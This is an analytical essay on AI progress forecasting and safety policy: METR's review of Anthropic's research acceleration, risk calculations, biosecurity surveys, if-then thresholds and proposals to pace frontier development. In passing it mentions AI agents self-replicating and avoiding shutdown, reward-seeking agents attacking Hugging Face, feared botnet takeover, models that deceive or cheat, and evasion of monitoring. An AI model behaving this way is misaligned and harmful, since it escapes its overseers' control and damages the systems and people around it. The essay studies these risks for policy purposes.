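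Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looked for the error by splitting the process into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress has sped up unexpectedly, at least one of these steps must be stronger than he thought. He changed his mind most about the first step. He changed it only slightly about the second because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a problem later. In a revision six days later, he added that the cause might be more help with coding than expected, better AI research, or something else.

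The estimate of 1.7 could also be too high. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range AI's share would be only about 1.2.

A measurement's unreliability matters more when the result is surprising. Suppose METR's method gives a figure of at least 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true speed-up is that large, and in 10% of cases where it is smaller. After seeing such a figure, someone who had trusted the model's 4% should be only 25% sure that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. Someone who had suspected the model of being too cautious, and started at 15%, should be about 59% sure. The two could read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether the true speed-up is probably that large.

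Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have corrected too far. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post but later changed his mind. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculated that, even if the true figure were seven, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team. He calculated that this implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times in their own work, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

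He thinks Anthropic's true figure is only slightly higher than that. He expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the company's acceleration as AI's help does, because a company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more experiments to run. His point that METR studied only AI research is also strong. Someone who expects AI to struggle in other fields, where data is harder to collect, has no reason in the report to change their mind about those fields. Naam's comparison with company records, in which agents manage only much shorter tasks, is another reason not to treat the new dates as settled.

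Some of the correction was overdue, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that many people were changing their minds late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about people who wait to see what they already expect before changing their minds. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

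People who shortened their timelines in November should be ready to lengthen them. Someone who gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, should lower that to 43% if none has arrived by the end of June.

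## How should a forecaster combine the two kinds of evidence?

A forecaster who brings forward the date of a superhuman AI researcher still has to decide how much more worried to be. The simplest method is to split the estimate in two:

chance of harm by a date = chance that the capability arrives by then × chance of harm if it does

A forecaster can multiply the probability that a dangerous capability arrives by a given date by the probability that it causes serious harm by then if it arrives. The rate of progress mainly affects the first probability, while tests, incidents and safeguards mainly affect the second. Suppose a forecaster puts the first at 30% for 2030 and the second at 10%. The chance of serious harm by 2030 is then 3%. If faster progress raises the first probability to 60% and the second stays at 10%, the chance of harm doubles to 6%.

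Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose half of that 60% is now early arrivals, before the safeguards are ready, with a 20% chance of causing harm, while later arrivals still have a 10% chance. The average is 15%, so the chance of harm by 2030 becomes 9%.

This calculation leaves out harm from AI that never gains the capability. Someone who fears both rogue agents and engineered viruses should do a separate calculation for each, because the two dangers depend on different capabilities.

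The first factor also needs a date and a definition. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. With the second factor fixed at 10%, the chance of harm would be about 0.1%, 2% or 7.5%, depending only on the date. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the tournament figure for 2050. In the tournament, they were forecasting whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. In the survey, they were forecasting AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, or to transform the economy as much as that would.

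### Is fast progress dangerous by itself?

However fast progress is, the chance of harm stays small if the capabilities it produces are very unlikely to cause harm. For example, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, and the chips didn't become dangerous just because they improved quickly.

The first factor also can't exceed 100%. The median sceptic in the 2023 exercise was already 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely raise that sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Faster progress could raise the estimate substantially only by changing the second factor.

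Faster progress can raise the risk of catastrophe by bringing dangerous AI sooner, which could leave less time to prepare or more time for something to go wrong before the forecast ends. A dangerous AI with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 10% chance of causing one by 2100 if it arrived in 2080, and about a 26% chance if it arrived in 2040.

Society may change more slowly than AI improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of the effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to test drugs.

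This is a good reason to expect a delay between a capability and any harm that depends on organisations adopting it, such as mass unemployment, but a poor reason to expect one before misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and rest their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares. But most defenders are organisations. If hospitals and water companies take years to change how they work, they will also take years to improve their defences, so slow organisations could make fast progress more dangerous.

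The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant correlation between the accuracy of the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. This comes close to testing an argument sometimes made by people who worry about the rate of progress, that anyone who underestimated AI progress has probably underestimated the danger too.

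The test is weak for AI because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The group that was more accurate on AI was therefore also more worried, but a comparison of two groups can't show that accuracy and worry are connected.

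A poor record of forecasting AI progress is a good reason to distrust someone's first factor, but only a slight reason to distrust their second. The tournament also suggests using the current trend as a starting point for the first factor, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended it. However, the rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

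### Why Cotra found the acceleration more alarming

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, much more important than the attack on Hugging Face. She wrote that if better AI keeps speeding up the work that produces better AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

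Cotra's judgement makes sense for someone who already thought that advanced AI would be dangerous. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that aren't Cotra's, that this person starts with a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, which gives a 20% chance of both. If the attack raises the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence to 60%, the chance of both rises to 24%. If the acceleration instead raises the chance of superintelligence by 2030 to 80%, the chance of both rises to 40%. The acceleration can therefore matter more than the attack, even though it is less dramatic news.

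A sceptic might start with an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it does, or 0.08% overall. The acceleration could raise the overall chance only to 0.1%, even by making arrival certain, while an incident that raised the chance of catastrophe after arrival to 1% would raise the overall chance to 0.8%. So the attack should have mattered more to this sceptic than the acceleration did, unless, like Yann LeCun, they thought it showed only that the sandbox was badly designed.

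### What would change the forecasters' minds?

The 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in the 2023 exercise looked for events that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes each, and longer forecasts on four. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out what each person should believe if the event didn't happen.

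These are the median chances of catastrophe for six of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
| Fast gains in AI efficiency | 0.3% | 0.1% | 32% | 23% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.1% | 20% | 24% |
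| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 0.05% | 0.11% | 10% | 26% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 24% |

One of the best tests of the disagreement was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude that leading models could work out how to replicate themselves in the wild, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and the worried group gave it 25%. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but were willing to learn from demonstrations, and this one would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold.

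Even after such a finding, the median sceptic would be at 1% and the median worried participant at 25%. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, partly because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely.

The tenfold increase is also less reliable than it looks. In an earlier quick forecast on almost the same question, the sceptics said the finding would raise their estimate only to 0.25%, and the worried group gave the finding a 40% chance of happening rather than 25%.

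Both groups cared about some kinds of progress but not others. Fast efficiency gains would have tripled the sceptics' estimate and raised the worried group's by about nine points. Neither group would have reacted much to AI solving novel mathematical problems, which the sceptics thought 20% likely by 2030 and the worried group 10%. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Someone who shares either group's views shouldn't be much more afraid because of these proofs alone, but might be if the proofs make them expect faster progress everywhere else.

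For each group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was a change of mind among people it trusted. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Deferring to well-informed people is reasonable, but they may be reacting to evidence the forecaster has already used.

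### A threshold that AI crossed early

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. They estimated it again for each of 13 capabilities that AI might have.

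The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Carlsmith's averaging rule implies that an expert whose estimate is 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the threshold is met gave the threshold at most a 20% chance of being met in time. Once o3 had met it, that expert's estimate should have risen fivefold.

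A later survey found no sign of that increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about outbreaks in 2028. Their median forecast was also 0.3%, although o3 had crossed the threshold and the question now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used different samples, so this doesn't show that anyone failed to raise their forecast as they had said they would. But forecasters can give a threshold much more weight in a hypothetical question than they do after AI has crossed it.

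A randomised trial soon provided good reason to doubt the importance of this one. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the AI models of summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The median forecaster in the later survey expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did so.

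Four successes among about 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 13%. The trial therefore contradicts the 27% forecast, but it can't rule out that AI gave novices some help. Current models are also much more capable than those tested. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

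The same people said their median estimate would be 0.7% after a more alarming trial, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought such a result was unlikely soon, and expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

A virology exam measures whether AI knows what to do, while the trial measured whether a novice with AI could do it. The trial is closer to the harm, so its result should affect the second factor more. But it would give less warning, because by the time a quarter of novices can do the laboratory work, somebody dangerous may be able to do it too.

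### When does waiting pay?

A forecast doesn't settle when to act. Let *q* be the chance that the warning comes too late, meaning that waiting leads to a harm that acting now would have prevented. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and *S* what waiting saves. Waiting pays only while:

*q* × *L* < *S*

If the loss would be 100 times what waiting saves, waiting stops paying once *q* passes 1%. To estimate *q*, a forecaster can multiply four chances, the first of which is the first factor of the earlier model:

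| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives by 2030 | 30% | 60% |
| The warning is then too short to prepare | 20% | 50% |
| Unprepared, people suffer serious harm | 10% | 15% |
| Acting now would have prevented it | 33% | 33% |
| *q* | 0.2% | 1.5% |

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if progress is slower. In the earlier example, faster progress tripled the chance of harm, from 3% to 9%. Here it raises *q* more than sevenfold because it also shortens the warning time. The rate of progress can therefore affect the decision to act more than it affects the forecast of harm.

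*S* includes the interest and better-aimed research that Robin Hanson hoped to gain by waiting, as well as the burdens of action that may turn out to be unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the weapons need hard-to-get enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. Restrictions on releasing AI would also burden companies that had harmed nobody and deprive the public of useful tools.

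Some precautions are much more burdensome than others. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. A long ban on stronger models would be far more burdensome. A forecaster can therefore start with the milder precautions and hold off on the others.

The 2025 biology survey gives enough numbers to try this out. The median expert put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

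Suppose governments wait until AI gives people this ability and then need three years to put safeguards in place. During those years they accept an extra 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, or 2.55 points in total. If the ability has a 10% chance of arriving, *q* is about 0.26%. If an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, waiting adds at least 255 expected deaths, or about $2.6 billion at $10 million a life. Governments should act now if doing so costs less than $2.6 billion more than waiting. The true figure could be much higher, since an epidemic might kill millions.

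A huge loss doesn't justify every precaution, because *q* includes only harm that the precaution would have prevented. People who fear extinction still have to explain how a proposed measure would make it less likely, and account for any new dangers the measure creates.

### What should make people less worried?

People who worry about the rate of progress should worry less if progress slows. In the 2023 exercise, a collapse in AI investment would have lowered the worried group's estimate from 26% to 10% and halved the sceptics' estimate. If Anthropic's acceleration fades in 2027, or turns out to have come mostly from extra computing power, anyone who doubled their first factor because of it should reverse most of that increase.

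A better response to the danger is also a reason for less concern, even if progress doesn't slow, and a forecaster who watches only the models would miss it. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 exercise, just after GPT-4 came out, and three of them gave the public and political reaction as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had begun to seem more feasible.

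People who rely on thresholds should worry less when AI crosses one and careful tests find little change, as the Active Site trial did for virology. The absence of a disaster is much weaker evidence, since even ten years without an epidemic would hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. Repeating the trial with current models would take eight weeks and could provide far more evidence.

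## Do safety policies use thresholds, pace or both?

A trial like Active Site's is most useful to an AI company that has decided beforehand how it will respond to the result. Several companies have published if-then safety policies, in which they name a dangerous capability and a way to test for it, and promise certain safeguards if a model has it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical skills create and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A company can test for this much as Active Site did, by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps with and without the model. Such a model would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, so the company has to add them or hold the model back.

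People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on an if-then policy. Someone who doesn't expect AI to help with weapons before 2040 gives up very little by promising to add safeguards when it does.

OpenAI has already rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical" in cybersecurity, one of the highest thresholds in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. AISI said that the models' break-ins to its hardest simulated network supported the rating. That test involved one simulated network rather than many real systems, but waiting for an AI to break into real ones would defeat the purpose of the policy.

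### When the tests run out

Companies find it harder to test whether AI can speed up AI research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its own software (reported in Benzinga, 2026). It also said its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", so they no longer registered improvements. Once every new model passes a test, the company can't use that test to rule the capability out.

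Surveying staff is a poor substitute. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that came out later, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

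A company that waits until AI can do all the research before acting could miss the period when research is already moving faster than the company can control. This is a reason to watch the speed of progress as well as what each model can do.

### A rate as the threshold

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made this case in a presentation at Anthropic in September 2023. He suggested two main warning signs. One was faster software progress, meaning improvement in AI that doesn't come from more computing power. The other was AI that could complete difficult AI research tasks by itself. He also recommended surveys and randomised trials to measure how much AI helped the staff. He wanted companies to have outside oversight, better information security and other protections in place by the time the signs appeared.

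Davidson used a small example to show why progress might accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find. One AI writes a research paper a month, and after three months it has written enough to double the number of AIs that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, two AIs finish them in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Data on image-recognition algorithms put the real figure slightly below twice, though Davidson called the data very noisy.

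Anthropic's policy now contains a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

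The second condition is necessary because progress can double for other reasons. It nearly did on Epoch AI's index in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. The phrase "fastest sustained rate" also helps because it sets the baseline at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, so progress has to double again from there.

Other companies have set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, without giving a number. OpenAI's 2025 framework had one for AI that cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speed-up is hard to mistake for noise, but after three months of it, AI has made as much progress as it would have made in fifteen months at the old pace. Google DeepMind's threshold could apply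 much earlier, but people could argue for a long time about whether "substantially" meant 1.3 times the historical rate or three times.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was the first serious outside attempt to find out whether such a threshold had been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

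Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. The doubling METR found applied to well-specified tasks.

The central figure of about 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the capability index and depends on including models the company hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

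The figure also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Some of the doubling may therefore reflect Anthropic adopting methods its rivals already used, rather than faster progress across the field.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It also acknowledged that it could be overstating the change, because progress might have sped up only on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, or because Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

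Outsiders can't check the most important reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible and likely to come up every time, because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research will often reveal how the company did it.

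### Twice as fast as what?

In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

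METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. If time horizons double about every 105 days, they would have more than doubled by the time the public found out.

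That same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document an American company files before going public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra read the policy and METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

The disagreement may come partly from the use of two comparisons. The policy, as Cotra describes it, depends on how today's progress compares with the past and whether AI is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research without AI. By the AI Futures Project's calculation, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.7. So progress could be twice as fast as before while AI's contribution was "not yet" a factor of two.

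Better measurement won't necessarily settle the matter. METR's broad range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. In proportional terms, 1.97 is near the middle of that range, so the true figure is about as likely to be above two as below it. There is also no important difference between 1.97 and 2.03. The words "or expects" in the policy offer a sensible solution. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so a company at 1.97 would need a good reason not to expect to reach two.

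### Asking everyone to slow down

If-then policies mostly tell a company how to handle its own models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which led him to worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

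He learned from the attack that agents were badly behaved, and from the acceleration how soon such agents might become much more capable. Either would have alarmed him less alone.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or cheat in ways that could teach researchers much about alignment. Robin Hanson similarly argued for waiting until there were concrete systems to study. Amodei now thinks such systems exist, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

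His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

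Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that applies equally to every company tends to preserve the leader's advantage, whatever its motives. Amodei's plan partly answers Karpf by asking governments to make some of its steps compulsory, but a company that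 helps choose the measure of progress can still favour one that suits it.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that in June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, arguing that a halt by one company would change who was ahead but have no wider effect. If every company takes this position, none will slow down until they can all check on one another. That makes the embedded evaluators more important than they look, because without them, companies that wanted to slow down together couldn't be sure that the others had.

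### A limit on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal in November. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. None of them would cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone. Progress would then move up a staircase, with safety research deciding when companies could take the next step. (Pachocki writes of perplexity, which is the same measurement as loss on a different scale.)

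A fixed limit of this kind has the advantage of taking effect sooner when progress speeds up. Suppose companies set the limit 0.05 below today's best loss. A company would take more than two years to reach it at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI from 2022 until early 2026, but about four months at the rate since then.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies can change the loss figure by altering how they train or test a model, and a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

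Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

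*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second drawback with a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. If the model gives no probability to any token containing Z, its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test text, so it would pass under any limit.

An auditor would notice an infinite loss but might miss a smaller distortion. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Its average loss rises by about 0.013, equal to roughly seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Larsen and his colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain models briefly to reveal abilities that a company might have hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, since a company can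 have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict.

The third drawback matters because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. A limit that led companies to do much more of this training might slow progress but also make agents harder to control. Lorica adds that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

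Larsen and his colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have discovered but aren't yet using. If someone lifts or breaks the limit, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. A rival could also steal the unused methods. They still favour the proposal, because researchers could use the delay and companies could improve the standard later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

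A limit on loss might slow progress by about half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared openly available reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their index scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a capability that was a year away would instead be about 23 months away. That delay would be valuable, but it is probably the most one could expect, because the companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve their base models. Companies that couldn't do so would put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

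Kaplan would rather track several things at once: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. A combination of measures is harder to cheat than loss alone, but it needs a rule for when the measures disagree. In 2026 progress looked about seven times as fast as before by OpenAI's loss, about twice as fast by Anthropic's index and no faster by Epoch AI's, so a company could have defended speeding up or slowing down by choosing which measure to emphasise.

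### Choosing a trigger

A capability threshold is the clearest of these triggers when the danger is specific. If a model can help novices make a virus, the company knows which answers to block and which customers to check. A finding that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't help the company choose a safeguard, because it applies to medical research and hacking alike. A model's loss is a precise number but is even less useful in practice, because nobody can say which dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.85.

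Capability tests are also easier for outsiders to repeat, at least once a model is public. If a company tests its own model half-heartedly, a rival or a government institute can embarrass it later by getting more out of the same model. Outsiders can't check the pace inside a company this way, because they don't know when it finished its unreleased models. The company can also influence the measured pace through its choice of benchmarks and baseline, and it may have reasons to overstate or understate it. In November, Anthropic was trying to attract investors, who might like to hear that its research was accelerating, while facing regulators who might dislike the same news.

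Pace can give the earliest warning, because it can change before any model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But it takes time to detect a change in pace. Suppose a company's index score normally rises by 15 points a year, and each model's score could be off by three points in either direction. After one month, a doubled pace adds only 1.25 extra points, which is too little to notice. After six months it adds 7.5, which is much easier to see, but by then the company has already made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

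A company should therefore start with inexpensive responses when its pace appears to rise, such as testing more often and giving outside evaluators more access, and keep the more burdensome safeguards for models that cross a specific threshold. It also needs to lower those thresholds or respond faster when progress speeds up. If progress becomes twice as fast, twice as many doublings fit into the same response time, so the ratio between the dangerous level and the threshold has to be squared. A threshold set at one-sixth of the dangerous level would have to drop to one thirty-sixth, unless the company learns to respond in half the time.
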